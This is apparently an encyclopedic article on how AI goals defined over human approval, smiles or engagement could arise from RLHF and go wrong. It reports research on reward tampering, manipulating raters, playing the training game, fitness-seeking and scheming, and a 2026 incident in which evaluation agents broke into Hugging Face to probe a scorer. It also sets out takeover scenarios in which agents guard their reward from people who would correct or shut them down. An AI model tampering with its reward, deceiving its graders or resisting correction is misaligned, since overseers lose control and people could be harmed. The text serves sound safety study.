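# Misaligned AI Goals Defined over Human Approval, Smiles or Engagement

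## What it means for a goal to refer to human reactions

Many AI systems learn from people's reactions to them. A company may put a thumbs-up button under each of its chatbot's answers and use the presses to train the chatbot to give more answers like the popular ones. AI safety researchers ask what a system trained this way might want if it became far more capable than the people pressing the button. It might want to give good answers, but it might also want the thumbs up itself, pleased users, or a high number in the company's records. The last three are goals over human responses, meaning that a reaction such as approval, a smile, a click or time spent talking determines whether the system has succeeded. These goals attract attention because they seem to give a powerful system a reason to keep people around.

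### Training signals and goals

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say that a system has a goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, and those outcomes are the goal. Saying that a system "wants" something in this sense doesn't imply that it has feelings.

The training signal, by contrast, is the number that the training process uses to adjust the system. In the thumbs-up case, the company computes it from button presses. The company would rather measure helpfulness but can't do so directly, so it uses the presses as a proxy, or measurable substitute. Proxies can fail in simple settings. Ngo and colleagues recount an experiment in which people's ratings were meant to teach a simulated claw to grab a ball. The system learned to place the claw between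 the camera and the ball, and the raters rewarded it because it looked like a grasp. The thumbs-up button has the same weakness, since people also press it when an answer flatters them. The newsletter essay *AI friends too cheap to meter* attributes the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o model to this signal, but that explanation is probably too simple because the model had several training signals.

A better proxy would still leave the goal undetermined, because training adjusts behaviour, and quite different goals can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy environment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and boxes scarce, the agent kept skilfully collecting keys it had no use for. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a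 system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The assistant would give much the same answers whether its goal was "help the user", "get the user to press the button" or "raise the count", as long as answering was the only thing it could do.

Scott Alexander (2025), in his *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the book's comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that spread their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception and join monasteries. The analogy gives reason to doubt that an AI's goal can be inferred from its training signal, though it doesn't show which goal a given AI will have. An assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings may end up with any of several goals related to approval, or with one that has nothing to do with people.

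Misalignment is the gap between the goals a system pursues and the ones people meant it to have, though the word has other uses. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three problems in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*: an AI may fail at its tasks, worsen social trends, or optimise for undesirable effects in the world. Only the third concerns takeover, in which misaligned systems gain effectively all power and people can no longer correct them. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people who speak of "loss of control" typically mean takeover too. Takeover is usually attributed to a superintelligence, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in a *Book Review* as an AI smarter and more capable than humans.

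### Four things the goal could refer to

Suppose training has given the assistant a goal close to getting the thumbs up. What it needs from the world to achieve that goal depends on exactly what the goal refers to.

The goal may refer to the recorded signal, the count in the company's database. Satisfying that goal requires a working memory device, power and some protection against anyone who might reset the number, but nobody has to press anything. Even "the recorded signal" is ambiguous. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that a system could raise the reward number in the log files without changing the reward that the training process uses. That would satisfy a system that cared about the log but not one that cared about the training reward, though neither would need a user.

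The goal may instead refer to an outward expression, such as a smile, a click or the words "good job". Something must produce that expression, but whether it must be a person depends on how the goal describes it. In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes (2025) considers an AI that wants a person to press a button. He argues that this differs from wanting reward as such, much as wanting to eat when hungry differs from wanting whatever the brain registers when one eats. He is unsure what such an AI would do with real power. It might force people to press the button, drug them until they wanted to, or accept a robot that presses it. A robot would satisfy the goal "the button goes down" but not "a human presses the button". If a human presses the button every time during training, the training does little to determine which of these goals the system learns.

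Yudkowsky's *Happiness maximizer* mentions an early proposal to train an AI to recognise pictures of smiling people and treat them as rewarding, so that the grown system would value happiness. Read literally, that goal can be met with pictures alone. The natural fix is to change the goal to pleasure, then, as objections arise, to happiness, to "true happiness", and finally to doing what the designers mean. Yudkowsky remarks that the word "just", as in "just make it want smiles", becomes less apt with each change.

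Those repairs move the goal from a facial expression to the mental state behind it. The goal now requires a mind that can be in that state, which is much more demanding than requiring a mouth that moves. It still doesn't require a human life as people know it. Pleasure can come from a drug or a false belief, and a person can feel approval of something she would condemn if she understood it. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer simulation can feel anything, so it is unclear whether the mind has to be biological. A system could truly have the goal of filling the world with delight and still place no value on anyone's plans, friendships or knowledge of what is going on.

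On the most demanding reading, the goal refers to the considered judgement of particular living people, meaning what they conclude about the system's conduct after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. To satisfy this goal, the system has to keep those people alive, informed, able to reason and able to say no, because a verdict is hardly a judgement if it could only have gone one way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) draws a similar distinction, using the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI might be aligned to. The list separates "revealed preferences", which are inferred from what people do, from "informed preferences" and from well-being. A company can infer a revealed preference from a thumbs up, but it learns little about what the user would prefer on reflection.

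Even this reading leaves a gap if the goal refers to what people *would* think. Byrnes observes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that a person who wants the approval of a friend, Zoe, also cares what Zoe would think when she isn't there. This is a large part of what makes the wish for approval decent in people, because it still affects how they act when nobody is watching. But an AI could pursue a goal about what Zoe *would* conclude using only a good enough model of her. The goal requires Zoe herself only if it refers to judgements she actually makes.

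### Who responds, how the responses add up, and for how long

Fixing the referent leaves three more choices open, and each of them bears on who is still there at the end.

The meaning of a goal that refers to human reactions depends partly on who counts as a responder, meaning whatever the goal accepts as a source of the reaction. If the goal accepts something other than an ordinary person, such as a simulation or a puppet, that is a stand-in. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a kinder-sounding goal, "free people getting what they want". They ask whether an AI with that goal might preserve a version of humanity edited to its taste, move everybody's brain into a digital environment, or count all animals about equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes,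 the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, but the goal's wording is loose enough to allow them, and "people who approve" is at least as loose.

A system's incentives also depend on how its goal combines different people's reactions. If seven of ten users press the button each day and three never do, the total is 7 and the average is 0.7. If the three who never press disappear, the total stays at 7 and the average rises to 1. If instead ninety new users arrive who always press, the total rises to 97 and the average to 0.97. A system that maximises the total therefore has a reason to increase the number of pleased responders, and a system that maximises the average has a reason to get rid of displeased ones. A third possible goal is at least one press a day from each of the ten named users. Removing the three would then make success impossible, and adding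 the ninety would achieve nothing. Of the three goals, only this one makes every existing person indispensable, though the system may still get the three to press by altering them instead of serving them better.

A goal with a ceiling also seems safer because a satisfied system might stop there. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that an AI's wishes for reward or approval may take few resources to meet, and that meeting them has practical value. It also describes how such modest wishes could still contribute to a gradual takeover, in which the AI occasionally gets around its developers' control to get more of what it wants. Modest wishes reduce the risk only if the AI expects people to keep meeting them.

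The remaining choice is the period. It has received the closest study for reward-seekers, AIs whose aim is to score highly in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes a system that cares about the reward over an episode, meaning the whole set of actions that share a reward, from one that cares only about the return on its current action. The return is the sum of later rewards, each discounted by how far off it is:

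G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number usually a little below 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of the same reward now. According to the essay, takeover is nearly impossible within a single action and much more plausible if the system treats its entire deployment as one long episode.

The period over which a goal counts reactions matters for human survival as well as for takeover. An assistant that cares about approval in the present conversation needs its user until the conversation ends, while one that cares about approval over the next ten thousand years needs responders for all that time. Nobody now alive will live that long without extraordinary medicine, so unless the goal names individuals, most of its responders will be successors to today's people. A system with enough power will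 influence what those successors are like.

### The hopeful argument

The hopeful argument is that a superintelligence whose goal is human approval would keep humanity alive, because only living humans can approve of anything and a capable system protects whatever its goal depends on. By the same reasoning, it might even guard humanity against war and disease.

A large imbalance of power doesn't by itself defeat this argument. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees, which people could eradicate if they thought it worth the trouble. Since people understand pollination, they have a selfish reason to protect bees. The argument also looks stronger for approval than for the other goals that have given people similar hopes. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares criticise xAI's plan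 to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, on the theory that such an AI would value humans as a source of both. Humans are only one of many possible sources of truths. But if the goal really is human approval, humans are part of its definition, and no machine, however clever, can replace them without changing the goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even an AI that really had to use humans might not treat them well. Farmers have to use chickens to get eggs, and chickens as a species have done well in numbers. But farmers bred hens that lay faster than the chickens of a thousand years ago, and put them in cages because cages were cheap. The need for eggs protects the supply of laying hens but does very little for any particular hen or for how she lives.

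The book makes a similar point with a fictional chatbot called Mink, as Alexander retells it. Mink's makers train it to maximise engagement, and it grows superintelligent. In the first version, it cages people and makes them chat around the clock while expressing delight. In another, it kills everyone and talks to artificial partners that are always engaged. In a third, it finds that certain strings of nonsense set off its engagement detector better than any conversation, and it arranges to receive them for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares call the cage version a toy example, too simple to be realistic, and none of these stories is evidence about what an actual system would do. They do illustrate how the hopeful argument conflates training an AI for engagement with keeping people alive and well. The training target is the same in all three versions, but people survive only in the first, in conditions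 nobody would choose.

So "humans must survive" is a conclusion with a blank in it. Which humans would the system keep, and in what condition?

Most arguments on that question assume a system powerful enough to choose freely among pressing the button itself, building something to press it, changing the people who press it, and leaving them as they are. Byrnes points out that a weaker AI, one that wanted its button pressed but could not seize the button or manipulate the person beside it, would do a great deal of useful work in exchange for having it pressed. He still calls the scheme a terrible plan, because it holds only until the AI finds an easier way to get presses.

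Many researchers would say that a misaligned AI is more likely to have a goal that doesn't involve people at all. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call scenarios in which an AI keeps humans "niche", and expect a superintelligence to consume the Earth for resources to pursue an unrelated goal. Mowshowitz agrees with the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, if "probably" is added. Alexander puts the probability of AI catastrophe below 25 percent, and attributes an estimate of 95 to 99 percent to Yudkowsky and Soares's institute. These figures cover every kind of misaligned goal, and only an unknown fraction of the risk would come from AIs whose goals involve people.

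## How training on human feedback could produce such a goal

After its initial training on huge quantities of text, a language model can only continue a text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from one such model, Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then rambles about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Developers turn a model like this into an assistant through further training, called post-training. The part of post-training that uses people's reactions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the output receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

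Lambert describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train the model to follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

### From a choice between two answers to a score

Suppose a user asks an assistant what it thinks of her plan to open a bakery. One answer points out that her rent would exceed her likely sales. Another tells her that she has a wonderful idea and will do brilliantly. A rater reads both and picks the better one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how developers gather many such comparisons and fit the reward model to them with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

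P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes the same probability as a function of r(A) − r(B), so only the gap between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73 percent chance, and a three-point lead about 95 percent. So if raters pick the flattering bakery answer in 73 of 100 comparisons, the reward model learns to score it about a point above the frank one.

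Converting raters' choices into scores loses any standard for what counts as good enough. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predicted chance that raters will prefer one answer to another, so a high score means only that they would probably choose this answer over the alternatives. The conversion also loses the raters' reasons. One rater may have chosen the flattering answer because she thought the plan was sound, and another because he liked the tone, but both choices are recorded the same way.

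### A reward model in place of the rater

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the language model towards the higher scores. A penalty holds it back from drifting too far from where it started. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* gives the quantity to maximise as

average score − τ × KL

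where KL measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one, and τ sets the price of moving. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same penalty as a way of keeping the model close to familiar data. The best possible solution has a simple form. The new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(score / τ).

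In the bakery example, suppose the original model gives the frank answer 90 percent of the time and the flattering one 10 percent, and the flattering answer scores one point higher. If τ is 1, the trained model flatters about 23 percent of the time. If τ is 0.25, it flatters about 86 percent of the time, and if τ is 0.1, it almost never gives the frank answer. A weak penalty can therefore lead the model to give the answer most raters prefer almost every time, even though 27 percent of the raters here preferred the frank one.

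Nobody reads the answers during this step, because the reward model imitates the raters and scores in their place. Training therefore already routinely replaces people with an imitation, as a superintelligence might one day do. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a research set-up that goes further, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the costly human feedback altogether. Researchers can then study how a language model exploits a flawed imitation of people by using a better imitation as the standard.

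Where the raters and the reward model agree, training can't distinguish a goal of winning people's approval from a goal of getting high scores from the reward model. If they disagree, the updates favour whatever the reward model scores highly. Even so, the language model may learn a goal that only real human approval would satisfy, just as a student who prepares for an oral exam with recorded questions may still want to pass the real exam. The language model has read a great deal about human approval, and its idea of approval may well involve people even if a network supplied its scores.

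Some developers skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation, as *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) explains, they rearrange the Bradley–Terry formula so that they can train the language model directly on the recorded comparisons. This removes one proxy for human approval, but the model still learns from past choices rather than from anyone's present reaction.

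### How much of training still involves people

RLHF accounted for much of the interest in post-training when ChatGPT made it famous, but Lambert now calls it "just one piece". He says it mainly contributes style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The newest large component of post-training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives mathematics and coding as the usual subjects, because a checker can compare a solution with a known one. For open-ended tasks without such a check, developers increasingly use rubrics, which divide quality into explicit criteria. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and the results are combined into one number.

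These changes make a goal about people less likely in one respect. A model that solves mathematics problems for an automatic checker gets no extra reward for being charming. If training tends to produce one goal that works in every task, "satisfy whatever is grading this" fits better than "please people", which would be useless in much of the training.

The shift away from training on human preferences matters less if training produces several drives that operate in different situations. A desire for approval could then survive in conversation, where developers still train on preferences, alongside a desire to pass tests in programming. Rubrics may also reward approval, since a judge that scores whether an answer is clear, polite and useful is estimating how a person would receive it. Lambert notes that large companies keep much of the most advanced research private, so outsiders can't tell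 how much each kind of training is used. On balance, the shift makes approval less likely to be a system's only goal, but it is weaker evidence against approval being one of several goals.

### From approval to the score, and from the score to selection

Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the training data are as consistent with a goal of winning approval as with a goal of helping. If raters never made mistakes, training would not favour either goal over the other.

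But raters make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty does. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) makes this a central step in its argument. Whenever raters preferred the compliment, an assistant that wanted their approval would get more reward than one that wanted to help the baker. Careful raters would reduce the difference, but any mistake that the AI can predict would still favour the assistant that seeks approval.

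Redwood Research describes two AIs with goals similar to this one. The first wants above all for things to look good to its developers, so that they never notice anything they would want to fix. The second sincerely thinks of itself as a helpful assistant, but training has distorted its idea of what users want to match whatever earns reward. If asked about its motives, it could truthfully say that it wants to give users what they want.

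Like human raters, reward models and automatic tests make mistakes, so an AI that aims at the score will score higher than one that aims to please people whenever the score and human opinion differ. Cotra explores this possibility through an imaginary company, Magma, which trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, from games and software to business advice. Alex's rewards come mostly from human judgement and partly from automatic measures such as a game score. Alex becomes good at planning and learns how its own training works, including the psychology of the people who rate it. Cotra compares it to a literature student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marks.

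Such a model would do what Cotra calls "play the training game". It would behave well wherever it expected people to notice, and manipulate them where that earned more reward. Once it had enough power, it could get even more by seizing control of its rewards. Cotra argues that most other motives would also give Alex a reason to seek control, so her conclusion doesn't depend on Alex wanting reward for its own sake. It does assume that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training works at that scale, and that the companies take only basic precautions. Her picture of a single model that acquires its abilities in one enormous training run was a simplification even in 2022. The point about predictable mistakes applies just as well to a reward model or a test suite.

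Redwood's January 2026 account of "fitness-seekers" extends this reasoning. A score matters in the developer's process because it affects which behaviour survives. An AI might therefore want a high score on its current task, or it might want to be the version that the developers keep and deploy, even if that meant a lower score. Redwood calls an AI with the second aim an influence-seeker. It would want people to choose it, and would care about pleasing them only as a means to that end. If it became too powerful to replace, it would no longer need people to choose it.

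Redwood gives another reason to take such goals seriously, besides their scoring well. Training reinforces a pattern of thought whenever it helps, which favours a single general aim that helps in every task. "Scheming", in which an AI behaves well only to gain power for some distant purpose, also rests on a single aim. But a scheming AI must also reason that it should seek reward because reward serves its plan, and stop when it doesn't. An AI that wants reward for its own sake doesn't need this extra reasoning. If a scheming model never uses the part about stopping during training, that part may weaken.

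This is an argument about plausibility, and Redwood calls it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise and expects real systems to have mixed and blurry motives. The goal also might not last. "High reward" has a fairly clear meaning during a training task, but it is much less clear how an AI would interpret it if the AI controlled the whole reward process. A small leftover desire about the distant future might then outweigh the desire for reward, because it would still give the AI something to plan for.

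### The case against reward as the goal

These arguments rest on the inference that training will tend to find the goal that would earn the most reward. Alex Turner disputes that inference in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents, because reward only strengthens the computations that led to it.

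A person could train a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button that rewards it. At first the robot's computations concern rubbish, bins and the movement of its arm, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button and could press it itself. But it has never been rewarded for thinking about buttons, and it can foresee that pressing would make it care about pressing and leave rubbish on the floor. If it cares about tidy floors by then, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner makes a similar point about people, who can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and still avoid it because it would change what they want.

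Turner also doubts that selection for reward singles out reward as the goal. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in its world, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things. Doing well in training therefore doesn't make reward-seekers more likely than any other kind of agent that would do equally well.

Turner has applied this reasoning to smiles. Suppose a person watches an AI through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever it makes them smile. People who worry about AI have tended to predict that a sufficiently clever system would either kill the person and hold the button down, or paralyse the person's face into a smile. Turner replies that each prediction requires many assumptions about what the AI has learned. He thinks the AI is more likely to learn many tendencies that are triggered by different situations,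 such as telling a joke when somebody is nearby. He still expects that something would probably go wrong, but he does not claim to know what.

Critics answered that training favours compact solutions, and that a general planner with one simple aim may take up less of a network than a long list of habits. Others replied that a compact mechanism can also generate different aims for different circumstances, just as "try to win" yields different plans in chess and in football. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as simple for a neural network, and one participant wished for an experiment to settle it.

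The robot has no thoughts about reward when its training starts, but a language model has already read about reinforcement learning, raters and benchmarks. It can therefore think about its score from the start, and RLHF may strengthen those thoughts. Turner conceded in a 2025 note that he hadn't understood this when he wrote the essay, and said that the question has to be settled by evidence. His argument still shows that we can't assume a model wants reward just because it was trained on reward, but it is much less reassuring about a model that thinks about its grader during training.

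### A mixture of drives

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that training an AI toward a target makes that target its goal, though they are far more pessimistic about the result. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth movements of its arm, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. They think it would most likely acquire a collection of such preferences, which would lead it to paint the barn red only under the conditions of training.

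Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the training algorithm keeps whatever improves behaviour soonest, and that a crude impulse is usually easier to find than an understanding of the purpose it serves. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares this to squirrels, which hoard nuts because they have an urge to, not because they are planning for winter. The few studies that Yudkowsky and Soares cite suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70 percent of what they hide, apparently because they forget where they put it. Evolution produced the urge long before it could have produced a squirrel that understood reproduction. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, developers rewarded chatbots for flattering users and got something like an impulse to flatter.

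That comparison makes their evidence for approval as a goal weaker than it first appears. They say that current AIs are learning to do whatever makes people press thumbs-up. The kind of flattery GPT-4o became known for fits that description, but an impulse to flatter isn't yet a goal over human responses. A system with the goal would predict how people will react and choose accordingly, so it would stop flattering a user who finds flattery irritating, while a system with only the impulse would carry on. The two look the same from the outside when the user enjoys praise.

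Good behaviour in ordinary cases is just as ambiguous. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* focuses instead on unusual cases, where Yudkowsky and Soares think AI behaviour already looks worrying. They expect a far more capable AI to encounter circumstances in which its odd drives produce entirely different behaviour.

For current models, a mixture seems the safest assumption. It requires only that training produce local habits, which it plainly can do, and it allows for a desire for approval that isn't the model's overriding goal. But it predicts less than the other accounts, because flattery in conversation and cheating on programming tests could come from a single desire for high scores or from two unrelated habits.

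### What models think about while someone grades them

The reasoning that models write down before they act is useful evidence here, because the disagreement with Turner now depends partly on whether models think about their graders. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had another AI review such reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, and the review detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR later documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents across all the major AI companies. METR wants investigators to ask which motives lay behind the worst incidents and how training produced those motives.

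In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Cotra, who four years earlier had imagined a model that studied its graders, was one of the investigators.

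Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, adds in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This makes a desire for approval a poor explanation for the attack. The agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and their developers were bound to object when they found out, so agents that wanted the developers' approval had a strong reason to stop. Wanting a passing score from software would instead have given them a reason to find out how the software graded them, regardless of what anyone thought of them for it.

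The case is still limited evidence about what such systems ultimately want. One internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and the evaluation involved hardly anyone to please, so any desire for approval had little chance to appear. The agents may also have wanted the score only because they took it to be the task, just as someone who crams for a driving test needn't care about test scores in general. The written reasoning does show that models can think about a scoring process in detail and take drastic action because of it, which Turner's original argument gave reason to doubt.

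In a chat product, an AI that wants a high score would be hard to tell apart from one that wants approval. When the score comes from users' reactions, or from a network that imitates them, the AI has to give pleasing responses to get it. Its behavior would differ only once it could get the score another way.

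## Taking control of the signal without the human

A user's opinion reaches a chatbot's training in several steps. In the thumbs-up case they run:

answer → user's judgement → button press → stored number → update to the model

Normally each step depends on the one before it. The user likes the answer, so she presses the button, and the stored number rises. But the program that updates the model reads only the number. If the AI could write the number itself, the update would be the same whether or not the user liked the answer, or was even alive. If it could only trigger the button, it would still need the button and the database, but not her opinion. An agent that can act directly on one step no longer needs the earlier ones, as long as its goal doesn't refer to them.

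A system whose goal is the recorded signal needs people only while they are the easiest way to raise it. Researchers call it reward tampering when an agent raises its recorded reward by interfering with the process that produces it, instead of doing the task. An older name is wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains.

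### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agent acts on an environment and receives observations from it through a "delusion box", a program that can replace any observation with a different one. The agent can rewrite this program as it likes.

Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box. A reward-maximising agent receives its reward as part of each observation, as a number between 0 and 1, so it sets the box to always show 1. An agent with a goal defined by its observations uses the box to produce observations that meet the goal. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses it to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up.

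The reward-maximiser doesn't have to be certain that the box works. Let p be the probability it gives to having such a box, and r the average reward it gets without using one. Using the box is worth at least p. Ring and Orseau value the alternative generously, at r if the box exists and a full 1 if it doesn't, which comes to pr + (1 − p). The agent will use the box at the latest when

p > 1 / (2 − r)

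If honest work earns 0.5, the agent gambles on tampering once it is about 67 percent confident that tampering works, and if honest work earns 0.9, at about 91 percent. Rewarding the agent well therefore delays tampering, but only until it has good evidence that tampering works.

They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Because the box already supplies full reward, the only remaining danger is that something will alter the agent. In a simplified case, a reward-maximiser's best strategy is the same as that of an agent that cares only about keeping its own code intact. The reward-maximiser falsifies only the reward and still sees everything else accurately, so it would look after itself much better than a drug addict would.

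Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems, and they assume agents with unlimited computing power. The results concern what a reward-maximising agent would do and don't establish whether training would produce one.

### Tampering with the rule and tampering with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws chains like the thumbs-up one as causal influence diagrams. Arrows run from the agent's decisions to whatever they affect, and on to the reward. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path from a decision to the reward. The user's judgement, the button and the stored number all lie on such a path. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists, because an arrow means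 only that one thing may affect another.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns information into reward, from tampering with the information it receives. A chatbot could change how the company's software counts presses, or it could feed the software false presses. They illustrate the first kind with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area:

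reward = D × (diamonds in the area) + R × (rocks in the area)

The designers want diamonds, so the reward per diamond, D, should be 1 and the reward per rock, R, should be −1. By mistake, the two values start out swapped. A user standing in the grid will correct them if the agent walks past, but the agent can also change them itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximiser does best by setting both to 1 and collecting everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the area, it records a reward of 3, while under the designers' intended values the total is −1. The agent then has a reason to avoid the user, who would set R back to −1.

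Everitt and colleagues then look for designs that remove the incentive. An agent can judge its future plans by its current reward function instead of the one it will have later, so it gains nothing by planning to make rewards easier to earn. Whether this helps the user depends on whether the agent considers how a changed reward function would change its later behaviour. If it does, it protects its current function, so in the grid it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current function will always guide it, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the squares, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

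They suggest handling false inputs by basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond over its camera knows there is no diamond there. This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly. The designs also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption would fail if, for example, the agent could change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

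These results show that reward tampering isn't an inevitable consequence of intelligence. But they apply to planning procedures that a designer specifies, and nobody writes a language model's planning procedure by hand. Everitt and colleagues set aside the case that matters most for RLHF, in which a trained model has developed aims of its own.

### A number on a box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would investigate where its reward comes from and so discover that tampering is an option. In an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number always accurately measures how good the world is, so the designers don't have to worry about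 measuring the wrong thing. They point a camera at the box, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

The agent has at least two explanations for its past rewards. The rewards may track what the box reports about the world, or they may track whatever number reaches the camera. Both explanations fit every observation so far equally well, because the camera has had a clear view of the box.

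To test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number in the camera's view, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The reward will be 1, because the software reads only the camera image. This refutes the explanation the designers hoped the agent would adopt, that the reward depends on the number on the box.

An agent may try this even if it thinks the camera explanation is unlikely. If the test uses up one step of work worth 0.6, the agent loses that amount once. If the camera explanation is right, covering the lens gives it an extra 0.4 on every later step. An agent that gives the explanation a 1 percent chance therefore expects to gain 0.004 a step, which makes up for the lost 0.6 after 150 steps.

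The interviewer asked whether designers could hold up paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal for this, such as another button. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while that button is up. He said that enough complications like this might make the camera explanation too elaborate for an agent to consider, and that he would like people to investigate that.

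The conclusion rests on six assumptions, which Cohen sets out in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of finding things out.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the designers' explanation as overwhelmingly more plausible than the camera explanation.
4. Experiments cost it little compared with what it stands to gain.
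5. Its range of possible actions includes some way of taking control from people.
6. It can beat less capable opponents at any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen gives examples where these assumptions fail. The third fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler explanation than one involving a computer on Earth that simulates chess. The fourth fails for an agent that maximizes only its next few rewards, because a test would use up too much of that period. He has also designed an agent that violates the second, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

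### Why people become a threat

The same argument applies to smiles. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens, after which it no longer needs anyone to smile, as long as the photograph stays there. The people who wanted real smiles are the most likely to take the photograph down, and according to the university, the agent might eliminate them.

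People could also switch the machine off or reset its memory. An interviewer for Hear This Idea suggested that an agent able to alter its own code could set its reward to the maximum and stop there, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that its developers would notice and shut it down the next day, so the alteration would be a poor plan unless the agent also secured the computer. By the same reasoning, a capable agent would avoid any tampering that people could detect and reverse. If he is right, good behaviour by such an agent is weak evidence of what it would do once it could defend its signal.

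People who posed no threat would still compete with the agent for energy, because it could always use more to make its signal a little safer, say by cutting the risk of losing it from one in a million to one in ten million. It could build defences against comets, for example. Cohen thinks this would eventually leave no energy for growing food. In an article that The Decoder republished, he and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Cohen doesn't expect other AIs to prevent this if they also want to control their own rewards, because the agent could offer to secure theirs too.

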